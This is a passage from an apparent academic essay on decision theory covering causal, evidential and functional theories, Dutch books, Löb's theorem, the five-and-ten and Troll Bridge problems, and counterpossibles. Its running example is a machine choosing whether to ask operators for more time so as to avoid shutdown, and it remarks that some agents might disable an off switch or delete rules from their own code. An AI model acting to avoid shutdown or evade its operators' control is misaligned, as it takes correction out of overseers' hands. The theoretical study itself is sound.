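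Gallow gives an example that suggests what the reason might be. You may take either of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which have the same contents. Each holds $100 if a perfectly accurate predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and $10 if the predictor foresaw that you would take Righty. According to evidential theory, taking Lefty is worth $90 more than taking Righty, so you should be willing to pay up to $90 to take it. A friend who could see into the boxes would think you were throwing the money away. Gallow's diagnosis is that you mistake control over what you will have reason to believe about the boxes for control over what is in them.

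The same mistake affects step 4 of Egan's argument. The machine's future credences may well be better informed, but the score of 24 for asking uses the credences it would have after asking, while the score of 80 for silence uses those it would have after staying silent. As the test of ratifiability showed, asking scores higher than silence on either set of credences. Step 3 therefore supports the causal recommendation, as long as we use each future set of credences to compare both acts.

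Murder Lesion is harder, because which act is better depends on which of Mary's future credences one uses. Cantwell (2010) argues in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* that Egan judges the case under a description inconsistent with the one causal decision theory uses, and that the case is therefore not a counterexample. But he accepts that the theory can recommend an act that looks wrong as soon as one has decided on it, and he thinks this is a problem for any account of how intentions develop.

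Fusco prefers to reject step 2. Some sentences change an agent's credences without working as evidence to conditionalize on. If you accept "it might be raining", for example, you should give rain a credence above 0. But someone who has already learned that it isn't raining gives rain a credence of 0, and conditionalizing on any proposition would leave it there. So accepting "it might be raining" can't consist in conditionalizing on a fixed proposition.

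Fusco thinks counterfactuals about chance could work in a similar way. If an agent is certain that A would give B a particular chance, it should adopt that chance as its credence in B after doing A. If it is unsure of the chance, it should average the possible chances, weighted by its credences in the counterfactuals before it acted. After asking, the machine's credence in shutdown would then be 0.58, the figure it used when deliberating, so it would have nothing to anticipate. The rule also works in some cases where conditionalization doesn't. A machine that was certain both of an empty schedule and of its own silence would give shutdown a credence of 0. If it asked after all, the rule would raise this to 0.25.

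But the rule makes the machine a poor judge of its own prospects. An observer who sees the request should be 85 per cent confident of shutdown, and it is hard to see why the machine should be less confident. Fusco presents the proposal only as a start, and in this general form it seems to create a worse problem than the one it solves.

### Changing one's mind before acting

Joyce's reply leaves conditionalization unchanged. Egan takes causal theory to require agents to rely on their initial views about what causes what. Joyce takes it to require the views they hold when they choose, which can change as deliberation gives them evidence about what they will do. He used this approach in his answer to Murder Lesion, where Mary deliberates until the two acts score the same.

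For the machine, deliberation ends differently. If its view of what each act reveals about the schedule stays the same, then

P(K) = 0.20 + 0.60 × P(R)

Asking scores 120 × (1 − P(K)) and silence scores 100 × (1 − P(K)). As the machine becomes more inclined to ask, P(R) rises from 0.40 towards 1 and P(K) rises from 0.44 towards 0.80. The score for asking falls from 67.2 towards 24, and the score for silence falls from 56 towards 20. The machine expects much less from either option, but asking scores higher throughout.

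Joyce can therefore recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem without recommending that Mary simply shoot. This is close to the combination Egan wanted, except that Joyce allows her to shoot once the scores are equal. In Death in Damascus, deliberation stops when the man thinks both cities equally likely, and he may then choose either.

Egan's other well-known case involves a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you care much more about staying alive, and you think that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing therefore looks worse the more inclined you are to do it, and better the less inclined you are. Schwarz suggests that the natural recommendation in such a case is a state of indecision. That is a reasonable account of what you should think while deliberating, but you will still either press the button or not.

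### Demski's sure-loss argument

The changes in credence that Joyce relies on may be open to exploitation. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (CDT is causal decision theory), Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out.

Demski's original example is Death in Damascus. The man chooses each city with probability 0.5, so on the causal calculation he has an even chance of living whichever he chooses. As he makes his choice, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he lives. Its causal value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he accepts. Once he has acted, but before he sees anything new, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 units in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he lives. He has now conditionalized on his act and is sure that he will die, so he accepts this too.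 The payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

He can foresee this, but it doesn't help him. The bookmaker will make the later offer whether or not he takes the earlier one, so when he chooses, the earlier bet still looks worth 0.5 to him.

Demski later produced a more general version, in which one bet is made before the decision and the other at the same time as it. In the machine's case, the bookmaker can use a ticket that is void if the machine stays silent. If the machine asks, the ticket pays the causal score for asking, 67.2, minus the value of the outcome. The holder receives 67.2 if the operators shut the machine down, and owes 92.8 if they let it carry on with its extra time.

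| When | Offer | What the ticket is worth to the machine | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Buy the ticket for 2 | 0.34 × 67.2 − 0.06 × 92.8 = 17.28 | Buys |
| At the decision | Sell the ticket back for 1 | If it asks, 0.58 × 67.2 − 0.42 × 92.8 = 0; if it stays silent, 0 | Sells |

The machine loses 1 whatever it does. The bookmaker could also charge almost 17.28 for the ticket and buy it back for almost nothing. He uses only the machine's credences and values, so he doesn't need to know the schedule or predict the machine's choice. The machine learns nothing between the two offers.

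A machine that foresaw the resale could refuse the ticket. But suppose the bookmaker will pay 1 for such a ticket at the time of the decision, whether or not the machine has bought one. The machine knows that if it hasn't bought a ticket, it will sell one it doesn't own. It now expects that sale to cost it 17.28, so it does better to buy a ticket beforehand for 2. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes two cases in which causal theorists willingly lose money. In the first, a single choice loses money on average, and the second adds another choice that makes the loss certain.

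The argument depends on the machine's credence in its own act. If P(K) varies with P(R) as before, the most it would pay for the ticket is

P(R) × (causal score − evidential score) = 72 × P(R) × P(¬R)

This is 17.28 when P(R) is 0.40, but only 0.71 when P(R) is 0.01. It is 0 for a machine that is certain what it will do. If the machine is sure that it will stay silent, it expects the ticket to be void. If it is sure that it will ask, both scores are 24, so there is no difference to exploit.

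Demski also assumes that the bets don't change how likely each act is. A commenter on the original post objected with an example in which an agent chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, but the agent would probably take the right path only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its decision, which would lose it another 1,000. Its causal expectation for going right is −10 and its conditional expectation is −1,010. A bet large enough to make the right path attractive would remove this difference, because going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered that the bets can be small. Before the decision, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and a cosmic ray has struck. At the decision, it sells the same bet for a tenth of that price, which guarantees a tiny loss.

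Random slips raise a further difficulty. Suppose the machine tries to stay silent and would ask only by slipping. It might agree to sell the ticket back as part of staying silent, then slip before the sale goes through. It would still hold the ticket in the one case where the ticket isn't void, so the bookmaker couldn't guarantee a profit. Demski answers that causal theory is also meant to guide such machines, and that under it they should still sell.

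Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones for any act with positive probability. But Demski now thinks an agent needs counterfactuals for the Troll Bridge problem, where conditional expectations alone lead to a bad choice.

### Which premise a causal theorist should reject

Levi and Spohn could say that a deliberating machine has no credence in asking, so it can't put a price on the ticket. But the bookmaker can sell the ticket before the machine begins to deliberate, when even Levi allows it to predict its own choice. The same reply works against the view of some philosophers, discussed by Schwarz in *A dutch book against CDT?*, that agents should treat the acts they are deliberating about as evidentially independent of the past. The machine's evidential score for asking would then equal its causal score, but only while it was deliberating. It would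 also have to ignore what it knows about the reliability of the test.

A causal theorist might say instead that a rational machine always knows what it will do. This would protect it from loss, but few agents could meet the requirement. Even a machine that follows fixed rules may be unable to work out what it will choose before it has to choose.

It is better to reject the assumption that an agent must be irrational if its choices on two occasions add up to a sure loss. Before the decision, the machine treats asking as an event to predict, and asking would be a bad sign. When it decides, it considers what asking would cause. Causal decision theorists already accept that the two perspectives can lead to different preferences. Before the evening test, the machine would pay to commit itself to not asking, but by the next morning it would rather ask.

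This creates two problems. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* says that the simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices. Buying the ticket and selling it back leaves the machine 1 worse off than doing neither, and the machine knows this. A causal theorist therefore has to explain why the principle applies to a single choice but not to a sequence of two.

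Dismissing Demski's bets because the machine values them from two points of view has another cost. Fusco notes that an argument for conditionalization also relies on a guaranteed loss from bets made at different times. Anyone who does so must either show that an agent who simply learns something doesn't value bets from two points of view, or defend conditionalization in another way, for example by its accuracy.

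## Agents that can prove what they will do

So far the machine has been unsure whether it will ask for more time. A deterministic program that can read its own source code might not be unsure, since it could in principle deduce its choice before making it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such a program that takes the worse of two options because of a valid proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

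An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent and its world are both programs, and the world pays 5 if the agent outputs 5 and 10 if it outputs 10. The agent has the code of both programs. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes 5, even though 10 pays more.

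Part of the explanation is that "if" in the agent's proofs means material implication, the textbook reading, so any conditional with a false "if" clause is true. If the agent doesn't take the $10, then "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get 10" are both true.

The rest comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can state claims about what PA itself proves. It would be natural to expect PA to prove, for every sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it does this only for sentences it can prove anyway:

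If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when P is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves L. Then it also proves that L is provable, and from these two sentences it proves P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". We assumed that it proves "if P is provable, then P", so it proves "if L is provable, then P". This amounts to L, so PA proves L. It therefore also proves that L is provable, and P follows. These steps rely on three conditions about provability. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Hilbert and Bernays stated them in 1939 and Löb later simplified them.

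For the agent, let P be "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this from the code of the two programs.
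5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" more generally for a conditional that makes an act look bad when it isn't. The shutdown machine could also find a spurious proof after reading an empty schedule, when asking is worth 120 on average and silence 100. If we treat these averages as fixed payoffs and make asking the default, the machine can prove "if I stay silent, I get 100, and if I ask, I get 0", so it stays silent.

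### Why more reasoning doesn't help

The agent has made no logical error that further thought could uncover. P is true, because the agent takes the $5. If it kept searching, it could also prove "if I take 10, I get 10", but the two conditionals are consistent. Together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true. An agent that gave up the search sooner would have done better, because it would have taken the $10 by default. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what happens when it does.

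In Jeffrey's theory, an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has an undefined conditional probability for what the $10 would pay, so it has no wrong figure to act on. The proof-searching agent does get a definite figure, 0, so it refuses the $10. Adding some uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. If it allows for hardware faults, it has a conditional expectation for taking the $10, but that expectation may mostly reflect what happens when its circuits fail.

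People can have absurd thoughts about acts they won't take without harm. Someone about to take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", which only confirms a good choice. The formal agent's absurd thought is about the better option, so it leads the agent to choose the worse one.

### Taking any act one has ruled out

The best-known repair is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that follows it. UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's program. The agent chooses in three steps.

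1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some act, it takes that act at once.
2. Otherwise it looks, for each act, for a proof of the form "if I do this, I get u".
3. It takes the act with the highest u.

Suppose the system proved that taking the $10 pays 0. It also proves from the world's code that taking the $10 pays 10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The first step of the agent's procedure would then make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore finds only the sensible conditionals and takes the $10. More generally, it takes the act the system proves best, if there is one. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction comes from running the agent's program, the agent takes one box.

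*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows that simple agents of this kind need the rule or something equivalent. Its agents go through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Every payoff is provable for an act that the agent provably won't take, so the agent records whichever payoff it checks first for that act. If it checks 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5. If it starts with the highest possible payoff for both, a bill that it provably wouldn't take would look at least as good as any other, and a sound system never proves that the agent refuses the better bill. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every search with the highest payoff, which has the same effect as playing chicken, is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are.

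*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) uses a similar order. Its procedure starts with the best outcome, looks for an act that provably leads to it, and moves to the next-best outcome if there is none. This works when a program evaluates its own acts, but it can fail when the program evaluates another program's acts. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which would be best for a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that this program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the best act.

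The rule has other drawbacks. Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given sentence is provable, so nobody could run it. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also limits what people can prove about the agent. If a machine followed the rule and its formal system were sound, nobody could use that system to prove that the machine would never disable its off switch, because such a proof would make the machine disable it.

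### Limiting the search

Stopping the search before it reaches a spurious proof may seem simpler, but it requires a limit on proof length, which Slepnev objects to as a "magic constant" because nothing in the world's program determines what it should be. If the limit is too low, the agent may also miss the sensible proofs.

A high limit on proof length doesn't avoid Löb's theorem, because the theorem also has a bounded form. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of length at most k that the other player will cooperate. If k is large enough, two copies of the program both find such a proof and cooperate. The self-fulfilling proof leads to a good result here, but the same reasoning leads the five-and-ten agent to a worse one.

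Searching for short proofs first solves the original five-and-ten problem, since the sensible proofs take only a few steps. It can fail if the world is harder to predict. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), an agent acts on any valid proof that a certain act is best. A program supplies it with a proof that the act paying 5 is best, although another act pays 10. The proof is valid because the agent acts on it. If the world runs a long calculation before it pays the 10, the sensible proof has to include that calculation. The spurious proof can omit it because the agent never takes the act that pays 10, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

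Proof length might instead distinguish serious conditionals from silly ones. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested calling "if A, then B" silly when the easiest way to prove it is to prove that A is false or that B is true. But which proof is shortest depends on the formal system, and someone could design a system in which the spurious proofs pass the test.

### Exploration and credences about mathematics

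An agent can also learn what its acts lead to by taking each one at random with some small probability ε. It will then eventually take the $10 and see that it pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore in this way. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. The agent can prevent such predictions by taking a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

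An exploring agent needs credences about its own program that it can revise as it reasons. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it gives every logical truth probability 1, including truths about what the program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language and improves them over time. The algorithm works like a betting market in which the prices are the credences. No efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm can therefore learn patterns in the outputs of long calculations before anyone finishes them.

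A logical inductor can still be wrong about an act that the agent never takes. If it predicts that the $10 will pay 0, the agent doesn't take the $10, so all bets conditional on taking it are void and nobody loses money by making that mistake. Exploration makes the agent sometimes take the $10, which settles some of those bets. With both logical induction and exploration, an agent that often faces the five-and-ten problem can learn the true payoffs.

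But exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, and an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

The shutdown machine could learn the wrong lesson in the same way. Suppose it chooses every day, normally stays silent, and asks only at random. The evening test can't predict a random request, so asking earns 96 on average and silence 80. The machine therefore starts asking regularly, but the test now predicts its requests and asking earns only 24. Staying silent at random earns 20, so the machine keeps asking, even though silence earned 80 on average when that was its usual choice. A causal decision theorist wouldn't call this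 a mistake, since asking was at least as good as silence every morning. But the machine never learns from exploration alone that a policy of silence earns more. Exploration can also be dangerous, because a machine that tries every act will eventually try the ones it can't undo.

### Troll Bridge

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a problem that affects agents even when all their conditional credences are well defined. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version, in which one act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other act yields 5. *Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and the explosion is worth −10.

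For an agent that acts only on proofs, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing because PA is inconsistent. The agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it's reasonable for it not to cross. But it also proves, by Löb's theorem, that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Now consider an agent that uses probabilities to weigh the risk. Suppose it has credence 1 in everything provable and credence 0 in everything refutable. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses, and if its credence that it won't cross is 0, it stays put. This is the forced-act rule again, and it ensures that the conditional expectations the agent uses are defined. If neither credence is 0, the agent chooses the act with the higher conditional expectation and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because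 its credence in crossing was 0. The agent can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. Either crossing had the higher conditional expectation, or my credence in crossing was 0 and the rule forced me.
3. My credences respect proofs, so the conditional expectation of crossing was −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying put.
4. So the rule forced me to cross, the troll blew up the bridge, and I got −10.
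5. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10.

The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is now −10, so it doesn't cross. If it were weighing risks and thought there was one chance in a hundred that it would be crossing for the dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The proof gives −10 instead, however unlikely the agent thought the dumb reason was. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, the agent would give up the chance of gaining 10.

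Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, which the troll punishes. *Troll Bridge* claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the argument above and stops. An agent that learned only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, would keep crossing if it was optimistic enough to start.

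One reader objected that the reasoning is sane, at least for the agent that acts only on proofs. To cross, that agent must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that PA is consistent, which it can prove only if PA is inconsistent. The reply compares this to judging a chess move. A player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane, and shouldn't reject it because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would go on to lose. I find the objection plausible for the agent that needs proofs, but much less so for the agent that uses probabilities, which could have accepted a small risk.

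*Troll Bridge* also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, where evidential decision theory advises people not to smoke because smoking is a symptom of the lesion. Crossing is a symptom of faulty reasoning, so the agent avoids it. But the agent can't easily drop the forced-act rule, because that rule protected it from spurious proofs.

### Two expectations that agree

A causal theorist can escape the argument at step 3, since counterfactual expectations don't have to follow from what is provable about an act. An agent might expect 10 from crossing even after proving that "if I cross, I get −10" is true as a material conditional. But by the sure-loss argument, agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ can be exploited. To escape the argument at step 3 without being exploitable, Demski proposed in 2021 that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation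 the agent really faces, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10. If it were provable that crossing pays −10, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it would still cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing pays −10 therefore wouldn't make it true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since there is no such proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations differ only in an imagined case that never arises, so a bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

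The troll could punish any agent that acts on counterfactual expectations. Demski thinks the problem would then lose its force, because the troll would be punishing every agent that doesn't choose by conditional expectations, and agents that do choose that way already don't cross the bridge.

The proposal supports the evidential answer for the shutdown machine. The machine's counterfactual score for asking would have to fall from 67.2 to 24, at least while it gives both acts non-zero credence.

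Demski hasn't supplied a method for making the two expectations agree. Experience alone may not make them agree. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. When the agent takes only the opaque box and gets $10, it can conclude that taking both would have paid $11. When it takes both and gets $1, it can conclude that the opaque box alone would have paid nothing. It never gets $11, but each conclusion is about an act it didn't take on that occasion, so nothing it sees proves the conclusion wrong. Demski suggests basing the expectations on bets that are void if the agent doesn't take the act, since bets about untaken acts then couldn't make money. But the price of such a bet on a safe crossing mustn't fall to zero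 just because the agent proves "if I cross, I get −10", and Demski left open how to construct such bets.

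## Supposing a different output of one's own program

If an agent shouldn't base its counterfactual expectations on what it can prove about its act, it needs another basis for them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that the agent suppose a different output of its decision procedure, whereas causal theorists would have it suppose a different act. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

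### From the act to the procedure

A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

On this view, a predictor who works from an accurate model of you is like a second calculator. A brain lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is not, because it doesn't work out what you will decide. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it allows people to smoke in the lesion case. Its formula differs from the causal one only in what the agent supposes:

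causal: U(a) = sum over outcomes O of P(O // I do a) × V(O)

functional: U(a) = sum over outcomes O of P(O // my procedure outputs a) × V(O)

In a structural model, a causal theorist intervenes on the variable for the act. A functional theorist intervenes on a variable for the function's output, which changes the act and anything else that depends on the same function.

The theory agrees with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem but disagrees about a blackmail case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017). A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter. He explains that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and won't pay. According to evidential theory, she should pay,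 since paying would be a sure sign that she has no termites. On the functional calculation, she should refuse, because her procedure's output affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites.

### Two kinds of evening test

For the shutdown machine, the recommendation depends on how the evening test works. Suppose the operators run a copy of the machine's procedure on the choice it will face in the morning. They schedule a shutdown with probability 0.80 if the copy asks and 0.20 if it stays silent. The copy always gives the same answer as the machine, so supposing that the procedure outputs "ask" means supposing that the copy asked too. The schedule therefore varies with the supposition, even though the operators wrote it before the machine chose.

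Now suppose the test only checks which of two factories built the machine. Machines from one factory ask more often, the operators schedule shutdowns mostly for those machines, and the machine doesn't know which factory it came from. Its credences in the five worlds can be the same as before. But a different output wouldn't have changed where the machine was built, so the credence in K stays at 0.44.

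| Evening test | Supposed output | Credence in K | Credence in S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy | Ask | 0.80 | 0.85 | 24 |
| Runs a copy | Stay silent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Checks the factory | Ask | 0.44 | 0.58 | 67.2 |
| Checks the factory | Stay silent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56 |

If the test runs a copy, the machine should stay silent, but if the test checks the factory, the machine should ask. Evidential decision theory recommends silence in both cases, and causal decision theory recommends asking in both.

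Functional theory also treats observations differently. When a causal theorist's machine reads an empty schedule, it conditionalizes on that observation and prefers asking, by 120 to 100. A functional theorist's machine instead changes the input to the function. Suppose the operators had run the copy on the question of what to do after seeing an empty schedule. If the procedure's answer is "ask", the schedule is empty with probability 0.20, and the score is 0.20 × 120 = 24. If the answer is silence, the schedule is empty with probability 0.80, and the score is 0.80 × 100 = 80. The machine should then stay silent even when it sees an empty schedule.

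MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presses this point with a harsher case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will kill you. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases wrote a note saying that she expected you to take the right-hand box, and so put the bomb in the other. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box, because if your procedure output "left", she would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put the bomb there. MacAskill thinks that someone certain of each option's outcome should take the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend verdicts of this kind by arguing that agents who follow them rarely end up in the bad situation and do better on average.

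MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours prints one. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but does the same arithmetic as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning there. A machine that was unsure whether the test ran its procedure could average the scores in the table, and the threshold for silence would again be one sixth. But if MacAskill is right, there may be no fact about whether the test ran the machine's procedure, and so nothing for the machine to be unsure about.

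### An impossible supposition

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the machine's procedure outputs silence, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world. "If my procedure output 'ask', they would shut me down" is then a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with causal theory. They wanted a general way to suppose any logical sentence true, which would let one ask, for example, how likely one famous conjecture about prime numbers would be if another were false. They found no way to define this, so their formula requires the agent to already have a graph of dependencies.

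If the antecedent of a counterfactual is impossible, it holds at no possible world, so there is no nearest world where the antecedent is true and the consequent false. Lewis's semantics therefore makes every such counterfactual, called a counterpossible, true by default. Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that this result is not peculiar to Lewis's theory.

1. The truth of "if A were the case, B would be" depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make B true.
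2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever B is. All counterpossibles are therefore true or all are false.
3. "If A were the case, A would be" is always true.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

This would ruin the functional formula. A machine that is certain that its procedure outputs silence would also be certain that if the procedure output "ask", the operators would shut it down (worth 0), it would run on with extra time (worth 160), and it would run on without having asked (worth 100). Adding these values gives asking a score of 260, although the best outcome is worth only 160.

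Williamson points out that true counterpossibles can still be informative. Someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates might hear from a trusted friend that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5, and can conclude that the two men could not have been identical. But this only tells the listener that the "if" clause is impossible. The machine may already know that about its own "if" clause, and it needs to know which outcome to expect under that clause.

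The philosopher Daniel Nolan gave the example of Thomas Hobbes secretly squaring the circle, which is impossible. It seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if he had, and true that they would not have. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) defends this judgement with a semantics in Nolan's tradition that adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. The model assigns each sentence a truth value directly at an impossible world, so a sentence can be true there while its logical consequences are false. Williamson attributes the judgement to a fallible rule of thumb that people use to assess conditionals.

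Normally, if B entails C, then "if A were true, B would be true" entails "if A were true, C would be true". Berto and colleagues give up this rule for impossible suppositions, because otherwise any contradiction would counterfactually imply every other. They show that the rule can still hold for ordinary counterfactuals if every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one, a condition that Nolan rejects.

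Impossible worlds let the machine's counterpossibles differ in truth value, but they don't determine which are true. There is an impossible world where the machine's procedure outputs "ask" and the copy asks too, and another where it outputs "ask" but the copy stays silent. Soares and Levinstein insist that copies of a function must vary together, so the first world has to count as nearer. MacAskill suspects that the nearest world with false arithmetic is nothing like the one they want. He argues that physical laws rely on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might not even contain atoms.

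Other philosophers extend structural models with variables for facts that couldn't have been otherwise. For the machine, let F be the claim that its procedure outputs "ask" and C the claim that the copy asks. The equations are then

C = F

R = F

S = K or (R and H)

where K has probability 0.80 if C is true and 0.20 if it is false, and H is the operators' hard line, as before. Setting F to true gives S the probability in the table, 0.85. There is no contradiction, because the model has no variables for the steps of the program that would show F to be false. This makes the supposition manageable, but whoever builds the model has to decide what to leave out and which way the arrows run.

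### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

The functional formula also requires the credences under the supposition to behave like probabilities. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), argues that they probably don't. A machine that supposes its procedure outputs "ask" presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms entail that the procedure outputs silence, and a probability function that assigns 1 to the axioms must also assign 1 to everything they entail.

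If the machine gave up the axioms instead, it couldn't tell what followed from anything. If it kept them and accepted everything that follows, it would reach a contradiction, as mathematicians do when they suppose that there is a largest prime, and every outcome would then follow. Schwarz also asks whether the procedure's outputs for other problems stay fixed. If they don't, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because of its advantages in a different one.

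Kocurek answers the objection about probability by separating the agent's logical words from the theorist's. Suppose an agent imagines that A and "not A" are both true. If "not" is the agent's word, both sentences have probability 1 under the supposition, which seems to break the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. But the theorist who states this rule uses "not A" to mean that A isn't true at the world in question. A is true at every world the agent is imagining, so the theorist's "not A" has probability 0 and the rule holds. The agent's "not A" is a different sentence, which is also true at those worlds.

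The machine could apply this to its table by adding rows for impossible worlds. Its credences would still sum to 1, since it would be dividing its confidence among rows, which need not be consistent by its own logic. This answers the objection about the axioms, but the formula for choice also requires each row to contain exactly one outcome, because a row in which the machine is both shut down and running has no obvious value. The rows can therefore be inconsistent about the machine's arithmetic, but not about what happens to the machine.

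Kocurek thinks one can do without impossible worlds. An agent can suppose that its procedure gives a different output by considering other interpretations of the words in the supposition and checking what holds at ordinary worlds under those interpretations. He and the philosopher Ethan Jerzak have shown that, for simple languages, this produces the same logic as impossible worlds.

### "The procedure I have" and "this very function"

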